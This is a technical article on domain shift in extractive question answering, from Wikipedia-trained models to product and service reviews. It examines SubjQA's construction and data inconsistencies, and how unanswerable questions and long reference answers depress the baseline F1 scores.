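# Domain shift in extractive question answering: from Wikipedia to product and service reviews

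## What is extractive question answering, and what changes when the domain changes?

Extractive question answering means answering a question by selecting a continuous stretch of words, called the answer span, from a supplied passage. For example, given a paragraph about weather and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the correct output is the single word "gravity", copied from the paragraph. The task differs from multiple choice, where the test supplies candidate answers, and from free generation, where a model composes a reply.

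Most extractive models were trained on questions about Wikipedia articles. Much of what people want to look up is in other kinds of text, such as customer reviews, where they might check whether a hotel's staff are helpful or how long a phone's battery lasts. Models that do very well on Wikipedia are less accurate on such text. The cause is usually called domain shift, a difference between the domain (the kind of text) a model was trained on and the domain it is used on.

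People still use extraction alongside generative chatbots, partly because a copied answer contains no invented wording. In *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a study of question answering for research, language models receive a question and a piece of text and must return the evidence word for word.

### How a model picks a span

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google first trained BERT, a language model, on books and English Wikipedia by hiding some of the words and having the model predict them. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on examples of one task.

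The question and the passage go in together as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token $i$ the network produces a vector $T_i$, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on everything around it, the question included. Fine-tuning for question answering adds only two new vectors, a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$. The probability that the answer starts at token $i$ is

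$$P_{\text{start}}(i)=\frac{e^{S\cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S\cdot T_j}}$$

and the same formula with $E$ in place of $S$ gives the probability that it ends there. A span from token $i$ to token $j$ scores $S\cdot T_i+E\cdot T_j$, and the model returns the highest-scoring span in which the end does not come before the start. That condition is needed because the best start and the best end, picked separately, can fall in the wrong order. During training, the procedure adjusts the model to raise the probabilities of the start and end that a human annotator marked.

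*SubjQA* (Bjerva, Bhutani and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of questions on customer reviews, includes the question "How amazing was the end?", paired with a movie review that contains the words "ending was absolutely awesome". Suppose a model gives "ending" a start score of 4.1, "absolutely" a start score of 4.4, and "awesome" an end score of 6.0 (the numbers are invented). Then "absolutely awesome" totals 10.4 and "ending was absolutely awesome" totals 10.1, so the model picks the shorter span. A person would accept either answer. The model's choice depends on small differences in the start scores, which it learned from the spans in its training data.

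Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, multiplied the start and end probabilities instead of adding raw scores. Within one passage, this ranks spans the same way, since the logarithm of a product is a sum. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so for longer passages they slid a window along the text and kept the best span across all windows. Another approach, one of three compared in *Causal Connections* (2026), labels every passage token as inside or outside the answer.

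### How a model declines to answer

Nothing so far lets the model say that the passage holds no answer. Devlin and colleagues added this option with a special marker token that BERT places at the front of every sequence. They treated an unanswerable question as one whose answer starts and ends at that marker. If $C$ is the marker's vector, the no-answer score is

$$s_{\text{null}}=S\cdot C+E\cdot C$$

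and the model returns its best span only if that span scores more than $s_{\text{null}}+\tau$. The threshold $\tau$ is a number that they chose to maximise the score on a development set, a portion of data kept apart for such tuning.

Suppose the no-answer score in the review example is 9.8. With $\tau=0$, the model answers "absolutely awesome", because that span's score of 10.4 exceeds 9.8. With $\tau=1$, the span would have to score above 10.8, so the model gives no answer, even though its scores are the same in both cases. A model fine-tuned only on answerable questions is never trained to decide when to abstain, and under the basic recipe it always returns the best-scoring span, however poor that span is.

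### SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0

Most of these models are trained on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*). To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 highest-ranked in English Wikipedia and hired crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, to write up to five questions on each paragraph. They asked the workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting from the paragraph. The workers also highlighted the answer to each question in the text, with instructions to choose the smallest segment that answered it. For each development and test question, other workers then supplied at least two more answers.

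The answers are mostly short and factual. About a fifth are dates or other numbers, a third are proper nouns and another third are common noun phrases. Only 3.7% are clauses.

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) argue in *Know What You Don't Know* that a model therefore need only find the span that seems most related to the question, without checking that the text supports it. For SQuAD 2.0, they had crowdworkers write 53,775 more questions that were meant to be unanswerable from the paragraph. Each question had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling next to the Bald Eagle Protection Act, so the Act is a plausible wrong answer when a worker asks for the treaty's name. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang inspected 100 of the new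 questions and found that 93 were unanswerable.

| Split | SQuAD 1.1 questions | SQuAD 2.0 questions | Unanswerable in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 87,599 | 130,319 | 43,498 (33%) |
| Development | 10,570 | 11,873 | 5,945 (50%) |
| Test | 9,533 | 8,862 | 4,332 (49%) |

### Exact match and F1

Two scores are standard. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predictions identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. For a predicted answer $\hat a$ and a reference answer $a$, both treated as unordered collections of words, precision $P$ is the share of predicted words that appear in the reference, and recall $R$ is the share of reference words that appear in the prediction:

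$$P=\frac{|\hat a\cap a|}{|\hat a|},\qquad R=\frac{|\hat a\cap a|}{|a|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Where a question has several reference answers, the one that gives the highest score counts. Over $N$ questions, with $a_n^k$ the $k$-th reference for question $n$,

$$\text{EM}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_k \mathbb{1}[\hat a_n=a_n^k],\qquad \text{F1}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_k F_1(\hat a_n,a_n^k)$$

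In the movie review example, the reference is "ending was absolutely awesome" and the model predicts "absolutely awesome". Both predicted words are in the reference, so precision is 1. Two of the four reference words are in the prediction, so recall is 2/4. F1 is $2\times1\times0.5/1.5$, or 0.67, and exact match is 0. If a second annotator had marked just "absolutely awesome", both scores would be 1.

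This result is harsh for a good answer, but the overlap score can also be too high. The span "ending was absolutely", which stops before the only word that matters, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/4, so its F1 is 0.86. Neither score checks where in the passage the words came from, so, as Fisch and colleagues point out, a matching string counts even when it comes from a different place than the one the annotator marked.

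People also miss exact matches. When Rajpurkar and his co-authors scored one crowdworker's answers against the others' on the original SQuAD test set, they got 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1. Most mismatches came from optional words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", and few came from real disagreement about the answer.

On an unanswerable question, a program scores 1 on both measures if it gives no answer and 0 if it gives any span. Because 48.9% of the questions in the SQuAD 2.0 test set have no answer, a program that never answers gets 48.9 F1 there, and one that always answers cannot get above 51.1.

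### What domain shift means

Write $c$ for a passage, $q$ for a question and $a$ for the answer, with $a=\varnothing$ when the passage contains none. A dataset is a sample from some joint distribution over the three. In the broad sense, domain shift means that the training and test distributions differ:

$$p_{\text{train}}(c,q,a)\neq p_{\text{test}}(c,q,a)$$

The joint distribution splits into factors, and each can change while the others stay put:

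$$p(c,q,a)=p(c)\;p(q\mid c)\;p(a\mid c,q)$$

In the narrow sense of domain shift, only the first factor, the kind of passage, changes. A new review dataset usually also has its own questions and annotators, so a test on it measures domain shift in the broad sense.

Researchers don't name these changes consistently. Dua, Strubell and colleagues (2022), in *To Adapt or to Annotate*, treat the question and passage together as the input. They use "covariate shift" for a change in the input distribution, "label shift" for a change in the distribution of answers given the input, and "full shift" for both. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) use the same three names in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a survey of over 400 papers. But *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "concept shift" for a change in answers given the input, and "label shift"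 for a change in how common each answer is overall. Machine-learning researchers also use "dataset shift" for any difference in the joint distribution, while the term "domain adaptation" came from language researchers working on the same problem, as *Cross-Lingual Adaptation using Structural Correspondence Learning* (2010) explains.

Dua and colleagues used 100 labelled examples per dataset to estimate the type of shift that a system trained on Wikipedia data faced on each new dataset. They classified a set of programming questions as covariate shift and a set of news questions as full shift. Of two biomedical sets, they classified one as label shift and the other as full shift. These classifications are rough, because they found the type of shift hard to determine.

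For reviews it is clearer to name the four things that can change.

One thing that changes is the text of the passages. A hotel guest writes, "Front desk clark was not friendly, when raised concern about parking rate". The sentence misspells "clerk", gives "raised" no subject, and sits in a string of complaints about smells and prices. Wikipedia's editors would have removed all of that. To isolate the effect of changing the passages, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated the SQuAD procedure on new text, including Amazon reviews, to create test sets called SQuADShifts. The way of asking questions stayed the same, but the questions still changed somewhat because workers ask about what a passage contains.

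The kind of question can change with the domain. A restaurant review in SubjQA reads "Amazing selection of wines, perfect for a date night". A worker following the SQuAD instructions might ask what the restaurant has a good selection of, with the answer "wines". The SubjQA question is whether the restaurant has a romantic vibe, with the answer "perfect for a date night". This second question shares no content word with the quoted text and asks for a judgement instead of a thing.

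**The annotators' convention for what counts as an answer can also change.** The instructions for SQuAD workers, which Miller and colleagues reused, mark down a full sentence naming Beyoncé's major influence because it repeats part of the question. The better answer is just "Michael Jackson". By that rule "absolutely awesome" is the better answer to "How amazing was the end?", but the model loses a third of its F1 because the reference in SubjQA is longer. Dua and colleagues left exact match out of their study because small differences in annotation guidelines can give a reasonable answer a score of zero. Convention is hard to separate from content here, though, because Bjerva and colleagues also asked for the shortest span and still got answers of six or seven tokens, compared with two or three in SQuAD. Opinions may take more words to state than names and dates do.

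**The share of unanswerable questions.** About a third of SubjQA's questions have no answer, whereas SQuAD 1.1 has no such questions. SubjQA pairs questions with reviews automatically by linking related opinions, such as a satisfying ending and a good script. The question "How satisfying is the ending?" may therefore be paired with a review that praises only the script, and the right output is then no answer. The share of such questions follows from the distribution's three factors and is not a separate one. It can rise because questions and reviews are poorly matched or because annotators are strict about what counts as support. It needs separate treatment because unanswerable questions are scored all-or-nothing, so a model that cannot abstain gets zero on each of them, however well it handles review text.

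The share of unanswerable questions matters even when the type of text stays the same. All SQuAD 2.0 passages are Wikipedia paragraphs, but a third of the training questions are unanswerable, compared with about half of the test questions. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang found that tuning the abstention threshold on the development set worked slightly better than taking the model's most probable output, and suggested that this mismatch might be why.

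## What is SubjQA, and how was it made?

SubjQA consists of English questions paired with customer reviews in six domains: hotels, restaurants, movies, books, electronics and groceries. The hotel reviews come from TripAdvisor, the restaurant reviews from Yelp and the rest from Amazon. Bjerva and colleagues made the dataset to study subjectivity, the expression of opinions and beliefs that nobody else can observe or verify. For example, "How good is this book?" is a subjective question and "is this a hard-cover?" is a factual one. For each pair, crowdworkers either marked an answer span in the review or recorded that there was none. They also rated how subjective the question and the answer were.

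### Why shared words were not enough

Building such a dataset requires pairing each question with a review that might answer it, usually by keyword search. For *AmazonQA*, Gupta, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019) took questions customers had posted on Amazon and ranked pieces of reviews by how well their words matched each question.

Bjerva and colleagues objected to building a dataset by keyword search because people often ask about opinions in different words from those reviewers use. A keyword search for "Is the restaurant vegan friendly?" can find a review that mentions "vegan dishes", but a search for a question about a romantic vibe would probably miss the answer "perfect for a date night". The dataset would therefore have too few questions like the second, and a model could do well on it by matching words. Bjerva and colleagues instead linked opinions that tend to come up in reviews of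 the same items, whatever their wording.

### One opinion pair from start to finish

The documentation that Bjerva and colleagues released with the data includes an electronics example that can be followed through every step.

First, a program extracted opinions from the reviews. Each opinion pairs a modifier with the aspect it describes, such as (quiet, speaker) or (bad, speaker). The program used an existing extractor called OpineDB for hotels and restaurants, and grammatical patterns for the other four domains.

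They then counted how often each opinion occurs in the reviews of each item. The counts form a matrix $M$ with a row for each item and a column for each opinion. They kept only items with more than 10,000 reviews and opinions found in more than 5,000 reviews. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates each count by the product of two short vectors whose entries are never below zero, $x_i$ for the item and $e_j$ for the opinion:

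$$M_{ij}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{20}x_{ik}\,e_{jk}$$

With only 20 numbers to describe each opinion, the fitting procedure gives similar vectors to opinions that are frequent for the same items. Bjerva and colleagues measured that similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(e_j,e_l)=\frac{e_j\cdot e_l}{\lVert e_j\rVert\,\lVert e_l\rVert}$$

As an example with invented vectors of two numbers instead of 20, (bad, speaker) could be (0.9, 0.2), (quiet, speaker) could be (0.8, 0.3) and (bright, screen) could be (0.1, 0.9). The cosine between the two speaker opinions would be 0.99, and the cosine between (bad, speaker) and (bright, screen) would be 0.32. Each opinion's neighbours were the ten opinions with the highest cosines to it.

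In the documentation, Bjerva and colleagues describe these links as implications, where "responsive keys", for instance, implies "good keyboard". The method can't establish which opinion implies which, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions. The counts also pool all the reviews of an item, so two opinions can be neighbours even if no single reviewer voiced both.

The next step was to choose topics, the opinions that questions would be about, and to prune their neighbours:

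- They dropped neighbours with a cosine below 0.8, because a review with a loosely related opinion would probably not answer the question.
- They dropped neighbours whose wording was too close to the topic's, because such pairs would be easy. For this they used a separate similarity score, computed from general-purpose word vectors, and a cut-off of 0.975.
- A topic needed more than five neighbours. It also had to be more frequent than the median opinion and less frequent than at least one of its neighbours.

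In the example, (bad, speaker) became a topic and (quiet, speaker) was one of its neighbours. A crowdworker saw a review that mentioned the topic and wrote the question "How well does the speaker work for you?" Crowdworkers were instructed to write a natural, grammatical question that contained the aspect, without using the bare template "how is the service?" or turning "the service is great" into "is the service great?"

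The program then paired the question with a review that mentions the neighbour, (quiet, speaker). The writer of a SubjQA question may therefore not have seen the review that is supposed to answer it. This is very different from SQuAD, whose workers wrote each question with its paragraph in front of them.

Finally, crowdworkers read the question with its new review. They marked the shortest answer span, or chose "unanswerable", and gave the subjectivity ratings from 1 (most subjective) to 5. In the example, the marked span is "speakers are too quiet", and both ratings are 1.

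The example also contains a mistake. The extractor recorded an opinion that the reviewer rejects, and the worker then marked it as the answer. The review opens with "To those who think these speakers are too quiet", advises those people to check their sound settings, and calls the product "incredibly designed".

### What the dataset contains

The table has the number of question-review pairs in each split, with average lengths in tokens.

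| Domain | Training | Development | Test | Review length | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 1,165 | 230 | 512 | 187 | 6.7 |
| Restaurants | 1,400 | 267 | 266 | 185 | 6.7 |
| Movies | 1,369 | 261 | 291 | 332 | 7.3 |
| Books | 1,314 | 256 | 345 | 285 | 7.8 |
| Electronics | 1,295 | 255 | 358 | 249 | 7.0 |
| Groceries | 1,124 | 218 | 591 | 165 | 7.3 |

Bjerva and colleagues split the data 80/10/10 by topic rather than by pair, so that no topic is in both the training and the test set. Some topics have many more pairs than others, so the test set holds 14% of the restaurant pairs but 31% of the grocery pairs. Some reviews are also much longer than average. A plot in an O'Reilly textbook chapter on question answering shows that many pairs in the electronics training set exceed 512 tokens, the most that BERT accepts.

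Workers rated 73% of the questions and 74% of the answers as subjective. The share of subjective questions varies little, from 70% for electronics to 76% for restaurants. In 97% of cases, the question and its answer were either both rated subjective or both rated factual. This agreement may be partly due to workers rating the question and answer in the same task.

About 58% of SubjQA's questions begin with "how". In part of SQuAD 2.0, only 8% begin with "how" and 44% begin with "what", according to *Subjective Question Answering* (Muttenthaler, 2020), a master's thesis supervised by two of SubjQA's creators.

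The answers also differ from SQuAD's in form. Bjerva and colleagues found that 64% of SubjQA's answers are independent clauses, such as "the staff was very helpful and friendly", 25% are noun phrases, such as "great bed", and 11% are fragments, such as "so much action". In SQuAD, under 4% of answers are clauses.

They also took 100 answerable questions and sorted them by the reasoning needed to get from the question to the marked text.

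| Reasoning | Share | Question | Marked text or its content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical (same words) | 18% | How small was the hotel bathroom? | "Bathroom on the small side" |
| Paraphrase | 28% | How amazing was the end? | "ending was absolutely awesome" |
| Indirect | 43% | How was the plot of the movie? | "so much action" and similar remarks |
| Insufficient | 11% | How do you like the episode? | A remark about high-definition broadcasting |

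The 43% of answers that a reader has to infer are the best evidence that the pipeline worked. For example, a reviewer who writes that a plot has "so much action" probably means that it is good, but doesn't quite say so. The 11% are noise, because the marked text doesn't answer the question. Bjerva and colleagues also report an average similarity of 0.77 between questions and answers, computed from word vectors. They call this low, but that is hard to judge without the same measurement on SQuAD.

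### Published figures against the released files

Some of the published statistics are inconsistent. Bjerva and colleagues give a total for each domain that is smaller than the sum of that domain's splits, and they report two different percentages of answerable questions.

| Domain | Sum of splits | Printed total | Answerable, lower figure | Answerable, higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 1,907 | 1,686 | 78.2% | 83.2% |
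| Restaurants | 1,933 | 1,683 | 60.7% | 65.7% |
| Movies | 1,921 | 1,677 | 55.7% | 62.1% |
| Books | 1,915 | 1,668 | 53.0% | 58.9% |
| Electronics | 1,908 | 1,659 | 58.9% | 65.4% |
| Groceries | 1,933 | 1,725 | 64.7% | 70.2% |
| All | 11,517 | 10,098 | | |

The split sizes are correct. Hugging Face, a company that hosts a copy of the dataset, lists matching example counts for all six domains, and the O'Reilly chapter also gives 1,908 for electronics. Each printed total is within 17 of the sum of the training and test sets, so Bjerva and colleagues may have left out the development sets. Hugging Face's documentation page, *Dataset Card for subjqa*, still gives the wrong totals, along with the lower set of answerable percentages.

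The share of answerable questions in the files available for checking matches neither set of published percentages. *Konopka QA* (2022), a notebook of code for a student project, loads all the hotel and restaurant files and removes the pairs without an answer, leaving 1,931 of 3,840 pairs, or 50%. The published percentages would leave 69% or 74%. Muttenthaler worked with a larger copy of 20,300 questions and counted 44% of its training questions as answerable.

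Half of the hotel and restaurant questions in the SubjQA files that people download are unanswerable, so the usual description of the dataset as about one-third unanswerable is doubtful for those files. Hotels also have the highest published share of answerable questions, so the unanswerable share in the other four domains may well be no lower, though someone would need to count the questions in their files to confirm this. Researchers who report a score on SubjQA should count the empty answers in the files they used rather than copy the share from the paper.

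The subjectivity labels have a similar problem. Each question and answer in the files has the worker's rating, an automatic score from TextBlob (a program that looks words up in a sentiment dictionary) and a true-or-false flag for "subjective". According to the dataset card, the flag is true whenever the worker's rating is below 4. Rows printed in the documentation, the notebook and the textbook chapter do not follow that rule:

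| Text | Worker's rating | TextBlob score | Flagged subjective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question: "How was the hotel?" | 1 | 0.00 | No |
| Question: "How well does the speaker work for you?" | 1 | 0.00 | No |
| Question: "Does the hotel offer good service?" | 1 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Answer: "Staff very helpful" | 2 | 0.30 | No |
| Answer: "Bass is weak as expected" | 1 | 0.51 | Yes |

All five should have the flag. In these rows, the flag seems to depend on whether the TextBlob score exceeds about 0.5. "How was the hotel?" asks for an opinion but contains no opinion word, so it scores zero. Anyone who uses the flags to compare subjective with factual questions is probably comparing questions that contain certain words with questions that don't. The workers' ratings are safer for this comparison.

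In their documentation, Bjerva and colleagues give 1 as the most subjective rating for questions but 5 as the most subjective for answers. A later correction, Hugging Face's *Fix subjectivity level description in dataset card*, lists 1 as the most subjective for both.

### How good the annotations are

Bjerva and colleagues hired workers through Appen, a crowdsourcing platform, and paid 5 cents per annotation. The platform showed workers five questions at a time, one of which an expert had already labelled, and removed workers whose accuracy on the expert-labelled questions fell below 70%. Hugging Face's listing wrongly describes the annotations as "expert-generated".

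Some of the questions break the writing instructions, which required grammatical questions and banned the "how is the ...?" template. The electronics set includes ungrammatical questions such as "Does the keyboard lightweight?" and "What is direction?", as well as "How is the camera?" and "How is the battery?", which use the banned template.

Some answers make no sense. For the hotel question "How many employees does the company have?", the marked answer is "18", which comes from a guest's sentence about travelling with an 18-month-old child. Some questions also seem to be wrongly marked as unanswerable. A worker marked "How is the battery?" as unanswerable for a review containing the words "the batteries held a charge", so a model that returns those words scores zero.

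The filter against similar wording also let some easy pairs through. In one hotel example, the topic (helpfull, staff) and its neighbour (helpful, staff) differ only by a spelling mistake. Some of the ratings are odd too. Muttenthaler's examples of questions rated objective include "How helpful is the front desk?"

These are individual cases, so they don't establish an error rate. An unanswerable question is also not necessarily an annotation error. Bjerva and colleagues point out that they pair questions with reviews based on opinions that occur together, which does not guarantee that a review answers its question.

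In SQuAD 2.0, by contrast, workers deliberately wrote the unanswerable questions. The ones that SubjQA's automatic pairing produces are more like a shopper's question about something a review happens not to mention.

### How AmazonQA differs

AmazonQA is far larger, with 923,000 questions, 3.6 million answers and 14 million reviews of 156,000 products. Real customers asked its questions, which is an advantage over having paid workers write them from a prompt. Gupta and colleagues cut the reviews into snippets of about 100 tokens and kept the ten that best matched each question. The answers are free text that other customers wrote, not spans of the reviews.

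SubjQA and AmazonQA have similar shares of yes/no questions. Bjerva and colleagues classify 15% to 17% of SubjQA's questions as yes/no, and Gupta and colleagues report 15% for AmazonQA. Bjerva and colleagues nevertheless describe their questions as more diverse than AmazonQA's because most are not yes/no questions. The datasets differ more clearly in what their questions are about. AmazonQA's tend to begin with phrases such as "does it come with" and concern a product's features, whereas SubjQA's concern what the reviewer thought.

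The two teams also used different methods to decide which questions were answerable. Gupta and colleagues trained a classifier on about 3,000 crowdsourced labels, and it marked 62% of all questions as answerable. Bjerva and colleagues had people label the questions, and argue that this makes their labels more reliable. That is plausible but not certain, because when Gupta and colleagues compared crowdworkers and their classifier with expert labels on 137 questions, the crowdworkers had an F1 of 0.73 and the classifier 0.74.

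AmazonQA's main drawback for extractive question answering is that nobody marked answer spans in it. To train an extractive model, Gupta and colleagues tried different rules for choosing spans automatically. The best rule took the review sentence that best matched the question. Experts checked 100 questions and found that this sentence answered the question in 58% of cases.

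## How far do Wikipedia-only models fall on SubjQA, and what inflates the figure?

When Bjerva and colleagues released SubjQA, they tested four extractive question answering models that had been trained on SQuAD but never on questions about reviews. Three were older designs, BiDAF, FastQA and JackQA, published in 2017 and 2018. The fourth was BERT-Large, which has 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

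The highest F1 among the four models on SQuAD was 92.9. On SubjQA, the best model averaged 30.5 across the six domains, 62 points lower, and scored no higher than 36.5 on any of them. When Bjerva and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each domain's own training questions, the best average rose to 74.1, still 19 points below the SQuAD score.

The scores for single domains appear only as bars, without printed numbers. If the model scored 36.5 on one domain and averaged 30.5 across all six, it averaged about 29 on the other five, so it did badly everywhere. After fine-tuning, BERT scored about 80 F1 on subjective questions about movies and books, but only 67 to 73 on those about groceries and electronics.

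Bjerva and colleagues attribute the 62-point drop to the change from Wikipedia to reviews and to differences in how people express subjectivity across domains. But SubjQA also has unanswerable questions and longer reference answers, and both would lower the score of a model trained on SQuAD even if the change to reviews had no effect.

### Which version of SQuAD the models learned from

The SQuAD version matters because a model trained on version 1.1 was not trained to decline to answer. Bjerva and colleagues write only "SQuAD", but they cite the 2016 paper, which describes version 1.1.

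The score of 92.9 also suggests SQuAD 1.1 rather than 2.0. The model was the case-sensitive version of a BERT-Large variant that Google pretrained by hiding whole words instead of pieces of words. In *New March 11th, 2020* (2020), the notes that accompany BERT's code, Google reports 92.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 for the version that ignores case. SQuAD 2.0 is much harder. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that a strong system with 86 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 got only 66 on SQuAD 2.0, even though the kind of text was the same.

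The dataset card on Hugging Face instead describes a BERT model fine-tuned first on SQuAD 2.0 and then on SubjQA. If that is right, the models that scored 74.1 and 30.5 may have been trained on different versions of SQuAD. SQuAD 1.1 is still much more likely for the 30.5 model, because a far smaller model trained on SQuAD 2.0 later scored twice as high on SubjQA.

### How many test questions have an answer

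Bjerva and colleagues report that about 65% of questions in the whole dataset are answerable, but they don't give a share for each test set. Ushio, Alva-Manchego and Camacho-Collados (2022), in *Generative Language Models for Paragraph-Level Question Generation*, trained models to write a question from a passage and an answer. They could only use questions that have answers, so the number they kept from each SubjQA test set gives a rough estimate of its answerable share.

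The last two columns of this table give the scores of two very simple strategies, explained below.

| Domain | Test questions | With an answer | Highest possible F1 if a model never abstains | F1 if a model always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 512 | 397 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| Electronics | 358 | 238 | 66.5 | 33.5 |
| Groceries | 591 | 379 | 64.1 | 35.9 |
| Books | 345 | 191 | 55.4 | 44.6 |
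| Movies | 291 | 154 | 52.9 | 47.1 |
| Restaurants | 266 | 136 | 51.1 | 48.9 |
| Average of the six domains | | | 61.3 | 38.7 |

These counts are probably slightly low, because Ushio and colleagues required every answer to lie within one sentence and may have discarded a few that did not. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "lmqg/qg_subjqa"*, the online listing of their data, shows one fewer question in every split, which makes no practical difference.

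The counts also suggest that the lower of the two conflicting percentages the SubjQA paper gives for each domain is about right. For the training and test sets together, the answerable share in every domain is two to three points below that lower figure. In the student notebook, only half of the hotel and restaurant pairs had answers, but Ushio and colleagues kept 2,503 of the 3,840 pairs, or 65%, so the notebook's filter probably removed some answerable pairs too.

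### Never abstaining and always abstaining

Let $A$ be the answerable share of a test set, $f$ the model's average F1 on the answerable questions, and $u$ the percentage of unanswerable questions on which it correctly gives no answer. Its overall score is then

$$\text{F1}=A\,f+(1-A)\,u$$

A model that never abstains has $u = 0$, so it cannot score more than $100A$ even if it answers every answerable question perfectly. That limit is about 65 by Bjerva and colleagues' count, and it averages 61.3 across the domains by the test-set counts above. No such model could have come near 92.9 on SubjQA, however much it had learned about reviews.

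If the best of the four models never abstained, its average of 30.5 came entirely from the answerable questions. Its F1 on those was therefore about $30.5/0.613$, or 50 (47 with the 65% figure). The overall score thus greatly understates how well the model found answers in reviews, though it still did far worse than on SQuAD.

A program that always abstains has $f=0$ and $u=100$, so its score equals the unanswerable share. That averages 38.7, higher than the best model's 30.5. The best model scored at most 36.5 in any domain, and the unanswerable share is above that in restaurants, movies and books, so the model certainly did worse than the abstaining program in those three. Overall F1 gives a great deal of credit for abstaining, which the model had not learned to do, so its low score doesn't mean it had learned nothing useful.

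### How much of the fine-tuning gain is abstention

Fine-tuning on SubjQA raised the best average by 43.6 points, to 74.1. Part of that gain must come from learning when to give no answer, because no model could score 74.1 without abstaining. At least 12.8 of the 74.1 points come from unanswerable questions, so the fine-tuned model correctly declined at least a third of them.

In the sample row that Bjerva and colleagues published with the dataset, the review ends with an extra marker word meaning that no answer was found. When the text includes such a marker, a model designed for SQuAD 1.1 can learn from examples to decline a question by selecting the marker as its answer span.

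Abstention could have contributed much more than the minimum. If the fine-tuned model declined every unanswerable question, it would get 38.7 points for those, leaving 35.4 from the answerable ones, where its F1 would be $35.4/0.613$, or about 58. The same calculation gave about 50 before fine-tuning. So training on reviews may have improved the model's answers by as little as 8 points, with abstention responsible for nearly all of the rest of the gain.

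The true improvement is probably larger, because the fine-tuned model was not that good at judging when to abstain. Bjerva and colleagues looked at ten of its errors and found that it often declined questions that had an answer. Most of those questions were subjective and had indirectly worded answers. For "How slow is the internet service?", the correct span was "Don't expect to always get the 150Mbps", which gives no actual speed and requires the reader to infer a complaint. Ten errors are too few to show how common this was.

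Unanswerable questions also complicate the main evidence that subjectivity causes the loss. Bjerva and colleagues found that BERT's gains from fine-tuning differed by as much as 23.4 points between factual and subjective questions. They take this as support for their view that the models handle subjective language poorly, which implies that the factual questions gained more.

But subjective and factual questions probably differ in how often they have answers. Bjerva and colleagues report that about 70% of the subjective questions are answerable, compared with 65% of all questions. Since 73% of questions are subjective, only about half of the factual ones can be answerable. Going from never abstaining to abstaining perfectly would by itself gain a model about 49 points on the factual questions and 30 on the subjective ones. The difference of 18 or 19 points is rough because the percentages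 are rounded, but it is most of the largest gap Bjerva and colleagues found. Comparing only answerable questions would have avoided the problem.

### Short predictions and long references

SubjQA's reference answers are six or seven tokens long, more than twice the length of SQuAD's. In Ushio and colleagues' data, SQuAD answers average 20 characters, while SubjQA's averages range from 49 for groceries to 83 for books. Review text alone does not explain the difference, since answers from Amazon reviews in SQuADShifts average only 18 characters.

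A model trained on SQuAD has learned to mark short spans. If it picks $k$ words from inside a reference of $n$ words, precision is 1 and recall is $k/n$, so

$$F_1=\frac{2k}{k+n}$$

If a model picks three words of a seven-word reference answer, F1 is $6/10$, or 0.6, and exact match is 0. If it picks two, F1 falls to 0.44. The model loses these points even though every word it picked is in the reference.

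In one example from the SubjQA dataset card, the question about a book is "What are the parts like?" and the marked answer is "This is a wonderfully written book". A model that returns "wonderfully written" gives the same opinion and omits only words that a SQuAD annotator would also omit. Its F1 is only 0.57 because it matches two of the five words left in the reference after the scoring program drops "a".

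If a model finds the right place for every answerable question in SubjQA, but marks only three words of a seven-word reference each time and never abstains, its average F1 would be $0.6\times61.3$, or 36.8, and its exact match would be 0. So a model that handles reviews well could score only 6 F1 points above the best of the four baselines.

Real predictions vary more than that. Some references are short, some predictions are nearly full length, and many predictions come from the wrong part of the review. Nobody has published the lengths of the baselines' predictions, so the number of points they lost this way is unknown. The calculation shows only that the loss could be large and would affect exact match even more than F1.

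### What changed with SQuAD 2.0

Muttenthaler comes closest to testing how much abstention matters. He scored three versions of DistilBERT, a compressed six-layer BERT, on 4,075 SubjQA test questions.

| Training questions | Exact match | F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1 | 34.59 | 39.66 | 5.07 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 59.58 | 61.70 | 2.12 |
| SubjQA | 76.04 | 76.49 | 0.45 |

The SQuAD 2.0 model scored 22 points higher than the SQuAD 1 model, although neither had trained on questions about reviews. Training on SubjQA added another 15 points, so 60% of the total gain came without training on reviews.

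Muttenthaler thinks the 22-point difference is most likely due to the version of SQuAD. That is plausible, but the comparison was not controlled. He downloaded the SQuAD 1 model already trained, but trained the SQuAD 2.0 model himself with his own settings. He describes its training data as 80% of the official training set, yet lists only 15,228 questions, about 12% of that set. About 46% of those questions were unanswerable, compared with 33% in the full set, so the training pushed his model unusually strongly towards abstaining.

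A model trained on 15,228 questions is unlikely to be much better at locating answers than one trained on SQuAD 1.1, which has 87,599 training questions. Better abstention, as he suggests, is therefore the more natural explanation for the 22-point gain.

In Muttenthaler's copy of SubjQA, only 44% of the training questions have an answer. If the test set has the same share, a program that always abstains would score 56.0, just 5.7 points below the SQuAD 2.0 model's 61.7. He doesn't report the share for the test set, but it is probably a little higher, because hotel questions, which have answers more often than those in any other domain, make up 26% of his test set but only 14% of his training set. The always-abstain score on the test set may therefore be a couple of points below 56. The SubjQA-trained model scores 76.5, about 20 points above always abstaining.

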